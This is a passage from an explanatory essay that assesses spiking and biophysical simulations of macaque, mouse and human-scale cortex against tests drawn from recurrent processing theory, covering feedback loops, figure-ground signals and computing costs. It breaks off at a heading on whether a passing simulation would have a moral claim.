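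To apply this to the whole cortex, Joglekar and colleagues strengthened the excitation between areas instead of the excitation within them. They raised it from 33.7 to 51.5, far beyond the level at which activity in the original network grew uncontrollably, and balanced it by raising the inhibition within each area from 19.7 to 25.2. The response in 24c became about 100 times larger but was still only about 1% of the response in V1.

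### The spiking version

Joglekar and colleagues also built a spiking model, because firing rates can't show whether neurons fire in step. It has 29 areas of 2,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons each, 58,000 in total, compared with about 4 million in the multi-area model. The areas have no layers, and any two neurons in the same area or in two connected areas have a 10% probability of being connected.

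In the first set of simulations, V1 received a 150-millisecond pulse and the neurons fired largely independently. With weak amplification, the signal stayed mostly in V1 and ventral stream areas. With strong amplification, it also reached parietal areas and parts of the prefrontal cortex, and about 16 of the 29 areas had a peak at least 5% of V1's. In the second set, the connections were stronger and the pulse lasted only about 10 milliseconds. The neurons then fired in synchronised volleys, which also reached the prefrontal areas when amplification was strong.

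The ventral stream responded before the dorsal stream, which Joglekar and colleagues acknowledge is the wrong order. The clustered model gets the order right. Pronold and colleagues add that the smaller network transmitted signals reliably throughout the cortex only in its synchronised state, and that each of its areas corresponds roughly to a single cluster in their model. The clustered model is therefore like fifty such networks running side by side, with weak connections between them.

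Joglekar and colleagues then varied the strength of the input to V1. Weak input activated mainly the occipital areas. As the input increased, the temporal areas gradually became active, and above about 95 picoamperes several parietal and prefrontal areas became active almost at once. This resembles "ignition", the sudden spread of activity associated with conscious perception in global workspace theory.

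When the group deleted all the feedback connections, the signal did not reach the prefrontal areas even with strong input. Activity remained largely in the early visual areas and the ventral stream. Feedback makes runaway firing possible in this network, but when inhibition balances it, it also amplifies signals enough for them to reach the prefrontal areas.

Joglekar and colleagues see this as support for the idea that feedback is crucial for conscious perception. That follows only if prefrontal activity is a sign of conscious perception, and they note that researchers still dispute whether even conscious report requires the prefrontal cortex. On Lamme's view, what matters is how removing feedback changed activity in V1 and its neighbours, but the comparison measured only how far the signal travelled. Joglekar and colleagues also liken the activity without feedback to what Dehaene and colleagues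 call preconscious processing. But that category includes recurrent activity within the visual areas, and deleting every feedback connection removes any exchange between those areas.

### The five tests

Both models have closed loops between areas and, unlike the original model, can carry a signal around them. They also produce a wave of responses that starts in V1 and moves up the hierarchy in a mostly sensible order. They therefore meet the first test and part of the second, but they lack the selectivity that the rest of the second test requires. The stimulus is a burst of random spikes or an electric current, with no edges, colours or textures. A neuron in the clustered model can "prefer" one of the fifty V1 clusters, but the modellers built this preference into the wiring and gave the clusters no visual meaning.

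The third test is whether returning spikes change V1's later response, and nobody has reported the necessary measurement for either model. Pronold and colleagues did not run the clustered model without feedback. Joglekar and colleagues removed the feedback but did not report comparing V1's response over time with and without it.

In the clustered model, the matching V2 cluster very likely has some effect on V1, because it fires at up to nearly 50 spikes per second and each of its spikes strongly affects the V1 neurons it reaches. But the direction of the effect is hard to predict, since feedback synapses onto inhibitory neurons are even stronger. The clusters are also recurrent, so a V1 cluster that keeps firing after the pulse may be responding to V2 or exciting itself.

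A direct experiment would be feasible. On six nodes of a supercomputer, Pronold and colleagues needed about seven hours to build the clustered network, compared with one minute for the original, and four minutes to simulate each second of activity. A run of 100 pulses, at one simulated second per pulse, would therefore take about 14 hours. Three versions would be enough for a first answer: one intact, one without feedback to V1, and one with the feedback replaced by random spikes at the same average rate. All three would take less than two days. A short pulse would work better than the usual 200 milliseconds, because V1's later activity would not be mixed with a response to continuing input.

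Neither model, as it stands, can pass the fourth test, the difference between figure and background. Joglekar and colleagues write that their network does not perform complex transformations of its input. In the clustered model, one could let each cluster stand for a position in the visual field and stimulate several neighbouring clusters to represent a figure. But feedback to a V1 cluster comes mainly from its own partners in higher areas, which carry little information about the neighbouring clusters. The weak connections between clusters do have an effect, since the 49 unstimulated clusters are slightly suppressed, but this would make clusters compete rather than group them into one object. A modeller would have to add higher clusters that draw on several V1 clusters and send feedback to all of them. Since neither model produces a figure signal, the fifth test, in which the signal disappears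 along with the feedback, can't be applied.

### Smaller models built for a task

The sustained late activity seen in detection experiments is easier to reproduce in models with less anatomical detail. In *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025) note that small simulations have reproduced it. These simulations arrange a few areas in a perfect hierarchy and send feedback through NMDA receptors, which act slowly enough to keep neurons firing after a stimulus has gone.

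The drawback is that such models reveal little about any particular brain. The designer decides which areas exist and how strongly they connect, so success shows that a mechanism can work, not that the cortex uses it. Klatzmann and colleagues also warn that small simulations may miss problems that arise only at scale, such as getting information through a large and strongly recurrent network. The failed pulse in the multi-area model is an example, since a network of a few areas with hand-chosen connections would not have revealed it.

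Some small models use measured connections. *The Neural and Computational Architecture of Feedback Dynamics in Mouse Cortex* describes one with three areas, V1, the posterior parietal cortex and the prefrontal cortex. It uses mouse connectivity data and is fitted to recordings from the same areas. The model reproduces both the spread of visual activity and the later spread of activity related to the animal's report. In the recordings, activity differed between detected and missed stimuli earlier in prefrontal areas than in the parietal cortex, and at about the same time in V1 as in prefrontal areas. Because the model simulates population averages, it cannot show which V1 neurons receive the feedback or what information about the image the feedback carries.

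Klatzmann and colleagues' model of 40 macaque areas also uses average firing rates. In its simulated detection task, V1 responded almost identically to detected and missed stimuli, while the prefrontal and parietal areas either became strongly active or fell back to rest. This fits experiments with faint stimuli, but when Supèr and colleagues had monkeys detect a figure defined by texture, V1's late activity was weaker on missed trials.

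## The Allen Institute's model of mouse primary visual cortex

The stimuli in the macaque models contain no edges or colours, so no neuron in those models can be selective for a feature of an image. The Allen Institute for Brain Science has built a model of mouse V1 that can be shown any film. Its neurons respond most strongly to stripes moving in particular directions, as neurons in a mouse's V1 do. But the model simulates only V1, so although its neurons act on each other, no simulated higher area responds to them and sends spikes back.

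Billeh, Cai and colleagues published the model in 2020, in *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-Scale Models*. Rimehaug, Stasik and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations*, later added feedback from a higher visual area. They supplied it as recorded spikes, so it didn't depend on the model's own activity, and it is unclear how much such a model can show about recurrent processing.

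### A disc of cortex with two kinds of neuron

The model represents a disc of cortex 845 micrometres in radius and 860 micrometres deep. Rimehaug and colleagues take the radius of mouse V1 to be roughly 800 micrometres, so the disc is about as large as the whole area. The disc has 230,924 neurons, slightly more than the multi-area model's V1 patch, which covers only a tiny part of a macaque's V1.

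The 51,978 neurons within 400 micrometres of the centre are biophysically detailed. The other 178,946, in a ring around them, are leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The Allen Institute included the ring because the outermost detailed neurons would otherwise receive input from only one side, causing artefacts at the boundary. A second version of the model consists entirely of point neurons. Each neuron has the same position, inputs and targets in both versions, so any difference in behaviour must come from how the neurons and synapses are modelled.

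Layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6 each have one class of excitatory neuron and three classes of inhibitory neuron. Layer 1 has a single inhibitory class, which makes 17 classes in all. The inhibitory classes are named after marker genes (Pvalb, Sst and Htr3a). Pvalb neurons form synapses on the target cell's body or within 50 micrometres of it, and Sst neurons form theirs farther out on the dendrites.

Even the detailed neurons have voltage-dependent ion channels only in their cell bodies, so current spreads and leaks along the dendrites without being amplified. This matters for feedback because Fişek and colleagues found that feedback in mouse visual cortex engages active dendrites.

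### How a film reaches the model

*Brain Modeling ToolKit*, a paper on the software that the Allen Institute used to build the model, describes how the model turns a film into input to V1. In the model, 17,400 filters stand in for the cells of the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes. The filters cover the whole visual field, and each converts the film into a train of spikes. They represent 14 types of LGN cell, with settings taken from recordings, and connect to V1 neurons according to anatomical and functional data.

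Because the filters have positions in the visual field, the V1 neurons can have receptive fields, unlike those in the randomly wired macaque model. A modeller could therefore use the displays from the figure-ground experiments as input to the mouse model.

The filters respond only to the film, so V1's spikes don't affect them. In a living mouse, however, V1 sends axons back to the thalamus.

Every neuron also receives input from a source that fires at random about once per millisecond. Rimehaug and colleagues describe it as a coarse representation of the rest of the brain, including the higher visual areas. The original model thus had a kind of substitute for feedback, but the source's average rate stayed the same whatever the film showed.

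### Fitted to gratings, tested with flashes

Billeh and colleagues tuned the model with drifting gratings, which are parallel stripes that move across the screen. Many V1 neurons prefer stripes of one orientation, and some fire more when the stripes move one way than when they move the opposite way. A common index of direction selectivity is

(R_preferred − R_opposite) / (R_preferred + R_opposite)

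where R is the neuron's firing rate. A neuron that fires nine spikes per second in one direction and three in the other scores 0.5, and a neuron with no preference scores 0.

The Allen Institute team set the strengths of synapses from the LGN using recordings of synaptic currents. For synapses between V1 neurons, they started with published estimates and adjusted them until the model's orientation and direction selectivity matched recordings. The match for gratings is therefore partly a result of fitting, like the plausible firing rates of the repaired macaque model. The model matched recordings less consistently with other stimuli, and it responded too slowly when a stimulus appeared.

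Rimehaug and colleagues tested the model with a flash, in which a grey screen turns white for 250 milliseconds. They compared the simulation with the Allen Institute's recordings from 58 awake mice, each with six Neuropixels probes, which are thin electrodes that record signals at many depths at once. Because the mice were awake, anaesthesia doesn't affect this comparison as it does the macaque ones, but the group averaged over all trials regardless of how alert the mice were.

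With the filters, the model's V1 responded 20 to 30 milliseconds later than V1 in mice, so the group used recorded LGN spikes instead. Recordings from 1,263 LGN neurons over 75 flashes gave 94,725 spike trains, which the group divided into ten sets, one for each simulated trial. They then drew trains at random from a set until each of the 17,400 LGN units had one. This works for a full-screen flash, which is the same everywhere in the visual field, but it would not work for a figure on a background, because a randomly drawn train is unrelated to its unit's position.

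All the simulated populations fired too much. The firing rates of layer 6 neurons and fast-spiking inhibitory neurons differed from the recordings by more than mice normally differ from one another. Weakening the synapses from excitatory neurons onto the fast-spiking neurons by 30% reduced their firing, but all the other neurons then received less inhibition and fired even more. The group therefore also had to weaken excitation and strengthen inhibition onto the other neurons. They multiplied various synaptic strengths by factors between 0.2 and 2.5 until every population's firing rates were within the range found in mice.

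### The late part of the electrical response

Electrodes also pick up the local field potential, a slower signal that comes mostly from currents through the membranes of many neurons. Researchers can use it to estimate where positive charge flows into cells (current sinks) and where it flows out (sources). Excitatory synapses on a neuron's upper dendrites produce a sink there and a source lower down. Current enters and leaves a point neuron at the same place, so comparing the model's sinks and sources with recorded ones requires its detailed version.

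Rimehaug and colleagues had usable recordings of this signal from 44 mice. In the typical pattern, a brief sink appears in layer 4 about 40 milliseconds after the flash, and a lasting one appears in layers 5 and 6 at about 50 milliseconds. At about 60 milliseconds, another lasting sink appears in the layers near the surface, with a source below it in layer 4. The typical pattern accounts for half of the variance between mice.

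The group compared patterns using the Wasserstein distance, often explained as the least work needed to reshape one pile of earth into another. Here the piles are the sinks and sources, spread over depth and time. A sink that comes 20 milliseconds late adds twice as much distance as one that comes 10 milliseconds late. They scaled the result so that the most unusual mouse had a distance of 1 from the typical pattern. The measure ignores overall strength, so a model could score well with currents that were much too large or too small.

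The original model had a distance of 1.84, and correcting its firing rates only reduced this to 1.26. The late sink and source in the upper layers were still weak or missing. The group suspected that missing feedback was the cause, because the late sink appears at about the time when several higher visual areas reach their peak firing rates. Feedback axons also end near the surface, on the upper dendrites of cells in layers 2/3 and 5. The lateromedial area (LM) has the densest connections to V1 of any higher visual area in the mouse, so the group added input from LM to those two layers. The distance fell to 0.41, and 39 of the 44 mice had distances below 0.5.

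| Version | Distance from typical current pattern | Similarity of firing rates, 60–100 ms | Correlation of layer 2/3 firing over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.84 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Adjusted synaptic strengths | 1.26 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| With LM input | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

The similarity in the third column is 1 when the simulated and recorded distributions of firing rates are identical. The figures are averages over five populations.

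Feedback isn't responsible for all of the improvement from 1.26 to 0.41, because the group changed other things at the same time. For neurons that receive feedback, they reduced the background input to between a fifth and a half of its strength, since that input had already partly represented LM. They also rescaled some of the inhibition and moved the excitatory synapses on layer 6 cells closer to the cell body to reduce an excessive current in the deep layers.

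Switching off the feedback in the final model 60 milliseconds after the flash gives a better comparison. The lasting source in layer 4 became a sink, and the sink above it weakened greatly after about 70 milliseconds. Rimehaug and colleagues predict that experimenters would see the same changes if they silenced the higher areas in mice at that moment. They did not replace the LM input with random spikes at the same average rate, so the changes could reflect the loss of general excitation as well as the loss of LM's particular timing.

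Firing rates are much weaker evidence that feedback matters in this model. They were already within the range of the mice before the group added LM. In layer 2/3, one of the main targets of the feedback, adding LM made the model's firing over time match the mice's less well, and the correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.36. Currents can change without a matching change in firing because they depend heavily on where synapses lie on the dendrites. When the group moved all the synapses from the LGN and from excitatory neurons onto the lower dendrites of layer 4 excitatory cells, those cells' contribution to the currents roughly doubled while their firing hardly changed.

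This limits what the result can contribute to Lamme's theory. In the monkey experiments, the late activity in V1 consisted of spikes, and neurons act on other areas through spikes. A simulation that reproduces the late currents shows that the input arrives in plausible places, but the currents matter for recurrent processing only if they change the spiking of V1 neurons. Rimehaug and colleagues make no claim about consciousness.

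### What open-loop feedback can and cannot show

To generate the LM input, Rimehaug and colleagues pooled spikes from 1,823 LM neurons, recorded in 42 mice during the flashes. They drew spikes at random from this pool to make one spike train, and sent the same train to every V1 neuron that receives feedback. Activity in the simulated V1 cannot change that train, so the feedback loop is open.

In one simulation, the group isolated the effect of feedback by removing the LGN input and the connections between V1 neurons while keeping the LM input. The simulated V1 received no visual signal, but LM spikes still arrived as though there had been a flash. In a living mouse, much of LM's visual input comes through V1, so silencing V1 would have greatly changed LM's feedback.

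Open-loop feedback is still useful for studying how V1 responds to a given input from a higher area. The LM spikes came from animals viewing the same kind of flash, so their timing is realistic, and a modeller can test which dendrites the spikes must reach to produce the recorded currents. The modeller can also remove the input at a chosen moment without the side effects of silencing part of a living brain.

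Because the feedback from LM is recorded, extra activity in the simulated V1 doesn't change it. The model therefore can't show how strong the loop between V1 and LM is, and the loop can't cause runaway firing. Runaway firing was the main obstacle for the groups that simulated many macaque areas, and using recorded feedback avoids the problem without solving it.

The model also can't show that the feedback is a response to what V1 detected, because the feedback is a recording that fits only the stimulus the animals saw. If the modeller dimmed the flash, V1 would respond more weakly, but the spikes from LM would stay the same. Those spikes also carry no information about position, because every V1 neuron receives the same spike train. The model therefore can't reproduce the position-dependent effects of feedback that Fişek and colleagues found.

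More detailed recordings wouldn't remove the difficulty. Suppose an experimenter recorded LM while mice looked at a figure, and played the spikes back to the right places in the simulated V1. Simulated V1 neurons with receptive fields inside the figure might well fire more than those with receptive fields in the background. But the recorded mice's brains would already have separated the figure from the background, and the simulation would only be receiving the result.

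A full loop between V1 and LM requires a simulated LM that V1 drives. Rimehaug and colleagues left out feedback from the other higher areas because there wasn't enough data on their connections, and simulating LM would take still more data, including its cell types and internal wiring. An easier intermediate step would be a statistical model that predicts LM's spikes from V1's and runs alongside the simulation. Its feedback would depend on the simulated V1, although LM would have no simulated neurons.

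### Versions since 2023

Long computing times have held back the detailed model. One simulated second takes about 90 minutes on 384 processor cores, so ten trials of 0.75 seconds take about 11 hours. An automatic search for good synaptic strengths would typically need thousands of simulations, so Rimehaug and colleagues adjusted the strengths by trial and error instead. They warn that their solution is probably one of many that would fit.

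Much of the later work has gone into making such models easier to fit. One approach is to train them like artificial neural networks. A program calculates how a small change in each synapse would affect an error score, then adjusts the synapses slightly to reduce it. This is difficult with spiking neurons because a small change usually has no effect on whether a neuron fires, and occasionally makes it fire when it otherwise wouldn't. Modellers commonly get around this by treating the threshold as a smooth curve when they calculate the adjustments. Chen, Scherr and Maass (2023), in *Data-based large-scale models provide a window into the organization of cortical computations*, trained a data-based model of a cortical circuit and report that its computational performance was similar to the brain's.

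*Modeling circuit mechanisms of opposing cortical responses to visual flow perturbations* (Galván Fraile, Scherr and colleagues, 2024) uses a model of V1 to study sudden changes in visual flow, the motion of the image across the visual field. These changes raised the voltage of some of the model's excitatory neurons in layer 2/3 and lowered that of others. Some neuroscientists explain such responses as a comparison between the image and a prediction sent down from higher areas. If a model of V1 alone produces them, an experimenter can't assume that similar responses in an animal come from feedback.

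Herrera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From point neurons to biophysically detailed networks*, fitted point-neuron models to recordings from 6,460 mouse and human cells. They also developed a way to convert a point-neuron network into a detailed one. The method matches each point neuron to a detailed neuron, then adjusts the synaptic strengths between each pair of populations so that the firing rates agree. Modellers can do most of the tuning on the point-neuron network, which takes less computation to simulate. The group tried this on the V1 model, then adjusted the result further to match recordings.

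The newest version, described in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026), has about 67,000 neurons and uses wiring data from electron microscopy. Training takes about ten hours on a single graphics processor. Networks trained only on responses to brief drifting gratings also reproduced responses to new contrasts and to natural scenes. This is stronger evidence for the model than the original match to gratings, because the training did not include the new contrasts or natural scenes.

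Ito and colleagues also removed the biological constraints on how synaptic strengths are distributed. Without them, the network's activity could stay realistic even though the wiring rules that normally emerged from training broke down. Realistic activity is therefore weak evidence for realistic wiring in this model, as it was in the macaque model.

These versions improve the fit, the neuron models or the wiring data, but they still model only V1 or a single cortical circuit. Simulating feedback requires modeling several areas, as the later simulation of the whole mouse cortex does.

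### A trained network with a closed loop

In *Long-Range Feedback Spiking Network Captures Dynamic and Static Representations*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained a feedback network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons to recognise human actions in video clips, instead of building it from anatomy. They then showed it two films that mice had also watched and compared its responses with recordings from six of the mice's visual areas.

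The network is a series of stages, each with several layers of neurons. At each time step it receives one frame of film, and the activity passes through all the stages. Each stage's output also returns to the start of that stage at the next time step, where it merges with new input from the stage below. The feedback therefore depends on the network's own earlier response.

However, the loop is short. If each stage represents an area, the feedback changes how an area processes input from the area below, but, unlike the feedback Lamme describes, it doesn't change the output of the area below. The timing is also coarse. Each step corresponds to one frame, or about 33 milliseconds at 30 frames per second, and the feedforward sweep through the whole network happens within a single step, so the model can't show the order of events in the first 100 milliseconds, when the sweep and the first signs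 of feedback appear in the mouse recordings.

The network has far more units than there were recorded neurons, and no unit corresponds to a particular neuron. Huang and colleagues therefore calculated how similar the network's responses were to each pair of frames in a film, and did the same for the mice's responses. A 30-second film has 900 frames and so 404,550 pairs. They then measured how well the two lists of similarities agreed. For each mouse area they used the best-matching network layer, so the score doesn't test whether later layers resemble higher areas.

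On the 30-second film, the network scored 0.520, and a similar spiking network without feedback scored 0.452. A network with feedback but no spikes scored 0.498, so spikes mattered less than feedback on this film. The mouse data, split in half and compared with itself, scored 0.821, which is roughly the best a model could do. On a two-minute film, the scores were 0.283 with feedback and 0.094 without, and the best a model could do was roughly 0.616.

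Feedback clearly helped, apparently by carrying information from earlier frames to later ones. When the group shuffled the order of the frames, the score of the network with feedback fell by up to 46.5%, while the score of the network without feedback fell by less than 9%. In networks trained on still images, which processed each frame separately, feedback made little difference. A network can remember earlier frames without separating a figure from its background, and Huang and colleagues didn't test for that separation. They also compared separately trained networks, so their results don't show what one trained network loses when its feedback is cut.

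### The two readings

On the permissive reading, where any recurrence counts, the Allen V1 model meets the theory's requirement even without the input from LM. Its neurons excite and inhibit each other, and a film drives them, so it also has the algorithmic recurrence on Butlin, Long and colleagues' list. Huang and colleagues' network also meets the requirement, although it has no local recurrence. Christof Koch, an author of the 2020 and 2023 papers on the Allen model, does not believe that simulating a brain on a conventional computer would make it conscious, whichever areas the simulation included.

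Lamme counts horizontal connections within an area as recurrent processing, so the Allen model arguably deserves more credit than this. But in the lesion experiment on monkeys, V1 kept its horizontal connections and still lost the figure signal. Local recurrence in V1 doesn't seem to produce the late activity on which Lamme bases his theory, at least in monkeys.

On the demanding reading, the Allen model fails the first test because its V1 has no closed loop with a higher area. It meets part of the second test that the macaque models fail, because its neurons are selective for something in the image, but the model has no higher area for the feedforward sweep to reach. Removing the LM input changed V1's later currents, which is some evidence on the third test. But V1 didn't cause that input, and the evidence that the input changes V1's later spikes is weak.

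Huang and colleagues' network has a closed loop, unlike the Allen model, and its stages have learned something about the content of films. But it doesn't have the anatomy or timing needed to compare its feedback with V1's late response.

Neither group tested figure against background, though the experiment would be straightforward with the Allen model. A modeller could show it the striped discs that Schnabel and colleagues showed to mice, and compare a V1 neuron's later firing with and without the disc. The original filters would have to supply the input, despite their 20 to 30 millisecond delay. If neurons responding to the centre of the disc fired more, the cause would have to be V1's local circuit or the thalamic input, since the model has no higher area.

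This would help to interpret any figure signal that remains in V1 when experimenters silence a mouse's higher areas. Any difference the model produced on its own would be an estimate of how much of that signal needs no feedback. The larger the difference, the weaker a figure signal in V1 would be as evidence of recurrent processing between areas.

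## The whole mouse cortex on a supercomputer

A simulated V1 can receive feedback that depends on its own activity only if the model includes the areas that V1 drives. In November 2025, the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications announced a simulation of the entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million biophysically detailed neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, and presented it at SC25, a conference on high-performance computing.

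The choice of conference reflects the team's aim, which was to show that a computer can run a model of this size and detail. In *Publication*, the developers of Neulite, the program that ran the simulation, list the paper's main achievements as the numbers of neurons and synapses, the detail of the cells and the efficient use of Fugaku. The Allen Institute's *Computational Modeling* page calls the simulation a "proof-of-concept", and the institute's announcement of the result reported no comparison with recordings from mice.

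### Cells and connections

Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the work, told GeekWire that each neuron is a tree of hundreds of interacting compartments. Each neuron also has 15 types of ion channel and a changing calcium level, according to a Japanese press release from the University of Electro-Communications (2025). Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations* states that the program places the main channels around the cell body and replaces each real axon with a simplified one. Like the Allen V1 model, the simulation therefore lacks the active dendrites that feedback engages in living mice.

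The team took the wiring between regions from the Allen Mouse Brain Connectivity Atlas. To make the atlas, researchers injected a virus at one site in each mouse's brain, which made the neurons there fluorescent, and then traced their axons to where they ended. These experiments show which way each connection runs, so a model can include both V1's axons to a higher area and the axons that return. Since the 86 regions are interconnected, the simulation almost certainly contains closed loops between areas. It is less clear whether the simulation distinguishes feedback from feedforward connections. The Jülich group distinguished them by the layers where axons start and end, but the Allen Institute's announcement doesn't describe such a rule.

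*Realistic coupling enables flexible macroscopic traveling waves in the mouse cortex* points out that nobody has a single-cell wiring diagram of the whole mouse brain. Modellers know roughly how strongly one region connects to another, but they have to use some rule to choose which individual neurons to connect. If that rule ignores what neurons respond to, a V1 neuron that prefers vertical edges won't connect preferentially to any particular neurons in the higher areas, just as in the macaque models.

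### Activity without an image

In its announcement video, the Allen Institute describes the simulated cortex as being in a resting state. Arkhipov told GeekWire that the model has no plasticity (its synapses don't change with activity), no neuromodulators and no detailed representation of sensory input. The model covers only the cortex, which holds about 10 million of a mouse's 70 million neurons, so it leaves out the thalamus.

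The published version of Neulite accepts only a constant current into each neuron as input. It can't read spikes from a file or include the "virtual" input cells that carry a film into the Allen V1 model. Neulite's *Changelog* lists spike input as a planned feature. The code that ran on Fugaku may have differed, but a constant current would explain how the simulated cortex could be active without visual input. Like the random spikes in the macaque models, it keeps neurons firing without carrying information about a scene.

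The simulation therefore probably meets the closed-loop test, but nobody can apply the other four tests until it receives an image.

### What a simulated second costs

In 2018, the Jülich group needed about 12 minutes of supercomputer time to simulate one second of the multi-area model. The later clustered version took four minutes on six nodes, the separate computers that make up a supercomputer. Memory was also an obstacle, because a program normally stores all 24.2 billion synapses. In 2021, James Knight and Thomas Nowotny fitted the whole macaque model onto a single graphics processor by recomputing the synapses whenever the program needed them.

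The mouse cortex simulation took at most 32 seconds to compute each simulated second, even though its neurons are highly detailed. Arkhipov told GeekWire that such simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time, and the detailed Allen V1 model took 90 minutes per simulated second. Most of the improvement came from using more hardware. The V1 model ran on 384 processor cores, while the mouse cortex used 145,728 nodes with 48 cores each, or about 7 million cores. For each simulated second, the V1 model used about 40 core-seconds per detailed neuron and the whole cortex used about 25. This suggests that computing time per neuron fell by less than half, though the comparison is rough because the cores differ and the V1 model also includes point neurons.

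Much of a supercomputer's arithmetic capacity goes unused in these simulations. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 7.31 quadrillion operations per second for the mouse cortex, less than 2% of Fugaku's capacity. The nodes spend much of their time fetching scattered data from memory and sending each other spikes. *CerebroSim* reports an average message size of 357 bytes in its own simulation, while network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes.

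The speed of a simulation also depends on how often its neurons fire. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) cites an earlier simulation of 1.6 billion neurons that ran about 643 times slower than real time for each spike per second of average firing rate. At one spike per second, a simulated second would take about 11 minutes, and at five, almost an hour. A fast run may therefore partly reflect a low firing rate, so a benchmark is hard to interpret without that rate.

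Arkhipov expects that a simulation of a macaque's whole brain could fit on Fugaku. It would have about 6 billion neurons, nearly 700 times as many as the mouse simulation. If computing time grew in proportion, each simulated second would take about six hours, and 100 one-second trials would take more than three weeks.

### Networks the size of a human brain

The Jülich Research Centre is also working towards a model at the scale of the human brain. Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that a team led by Markus Diesmann, a co-author of the multi-area model, tested a spiking network on JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich. The network had 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about as many as the human cerebral cortex. The test shows that the machine has room for a human-sized model, and the team plans to combine several models of smaller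 regions into one simulation.

Feng and colleagues, at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, went further in September 2026 with a simulation of 86 billion neurons, the number in the whole human brain. It ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Because a spike takes time to travel along an axon, their program can hold a spike that is due several steps later and send it in one large packet with others going to the same place. The program also recomputes synapses, as Knight and Nowotny's did.

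Synapses can be recomputed because they come from a random-number generator, which produces the same ones each time it starts from the same seed. A synapse whose strength had changed through learning would have to be stored, because the original rule could no longer reproduce it. The method is therefore best suited to networks whose activity leaves no lasting changes, and Lamme's argument from learning does not support the idea that such networks are conscious.

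These networks also differ greatly in how densely they are connected, which their size doesn't show. Feng and colleagues describe an earlier human-scale simulation, Digital Brain, that used 14,012 graphics processors.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-area macaque model | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 5,900 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 |
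| Cortex-sized test on JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | 5,000 |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,200 |

Some of the low figures are reasonable. About four fifths of the neurons in a human brain are in the cerebellum, and most of those have only a few inputs, so the average number of inputs per neuron should be lower for the whole brain than for the cortex. But the mouse figure of 2,900 covers only the cortex, and it is half that of the macaque model. A network's behaviour depends on this number, so it matters whether the figure reflects measurements in mice or the limits of the supercomputer.

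### Why size and detail don't show recurrent processing

The figures in the announcements of the mouse simulation can't be evidence that recurrent processing occurs in it, because they would hardly change if each area received random spikes at the same average rate instead of input from other areas. The simulation would still have 9 million neurons, hundreds of compartments in each and most of its synapses, and it would probably run about as fast, but no activity could pass from V1 to a higher area and back.

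Feng and colleagues report two further measures, which have the same limitation. Their weak-scaling efficiency of 91% means the time per step stays almost constant when the network and the number of nodes grow together. Their strong-scaling efficiency of 94% means adding nodes to a network of fixed size speeds it up almost in proportion. Both measure how well the program uses the machine, so a network with meaningless connections could score as well as one copied from a brain.

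Diesmann told *New Scientist* that "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones", and the runaway firing and failed pulse in the macaque model give this some support. But a network can be large enough to have these problems without containing anything Lamme describes. The toy network passes all five tests with only twenty neurons, while a network of 20 billion randomly connected neurons that receives no image passes at most the first.

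Greater cellular detail helps explain how a neuron turns its input into spikes. This could matter for feedback if the model included active channels in the dendrites and put feedback synapses in the right places. Even then, the detail would only show what a feedback spike does when it arrives, and recurrent processing theory also requires that the spike depend on what the lower area detected.

Arkhipov told GeekWire that getting a simulated brain to run "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate", and that realistic simulations would need much more experimental data and model building. Nowotny made a similar point about the JUPITER plans, telling *New Scientist* that "We can't actually build brains", even if simulations reach the size of one. The Allen Institute's announcement is more ambitious. It lists studying consciousness, epilepsy and Alzheimer's disease among the possible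 uses of the mouse simulation, though it does not suggest that the simulated cortex is conscious.

### Data and validation

The computing power for a direct test of feedback already exists. The three-way comparison proposed for the clustered macaque model needs 300 simulated seconds. Fugaku takes 32 seconds to simulate each second of mouse cortex, so the same comparison in the mouse model would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. Time on the whole of Fugaku is scarce, though, and the team needed technical support from a special programme to use it.

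The simulation first needs visual input. Neulite would have to accept spikes before a modeller could connect the film filters of the Allen V1 model to the simulated V1. The higher areas would also need neurons that respond to something in the film. That is harder, because the V1 model's selectivity came from recordings and tuning that took years for a single area.

The number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of areas. With 86 regions, there are 7,310 possible connections from one region to another, counting each direction separately. If every region had the 17 classes of neuron in the Allen V1 model, there would be 289 pairs of classes per connection, or about 2.1 million pairs across the cortex. Many pairs would be unconnected, but a modeller has to decide which ones and set the strength of the rest. The atlas maps the connections between regions, but far fewer experiments have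 identified which classes of neuron they link.

Models of the human brain are based on even less data. Feng and colleagues derived theirs from brain scans, including diffusion imaging, which can't show which way signals travel along a bundle of axons. Modellers who want feedback connections to differ from feedforward ones must therefore use another source, as Pronold and colleagues did when they borrowed layer rules from the macaque. Feng and colleagues write that their simulator makes biologically constrained models of the human brain practical for studying disorders, but that detailed data remain scarce and recordings of spikes with precise anatomical and synaptic detail do not yet scale.

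More activity data would help only if it could distinguish between possible wirings. When Ito and colleagues removed the biological constraints from their V1 model, its activity stayed realistic but its wiring became unrealistic. A whole-cortex model has many more connection strengths to adjust, so it should be even easier to match firing rates with the wrong wiring. Recordings made while experimenters silence the higher areas would be a stronger check. If silencing those areas reduced the late response in a simulated V1 as much as it does in a mouse's, and the modeller had not fitted that result, this would be evidence that the model's feedback works as it does in the animal.

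## Would a simulation that passed have a moral claim?

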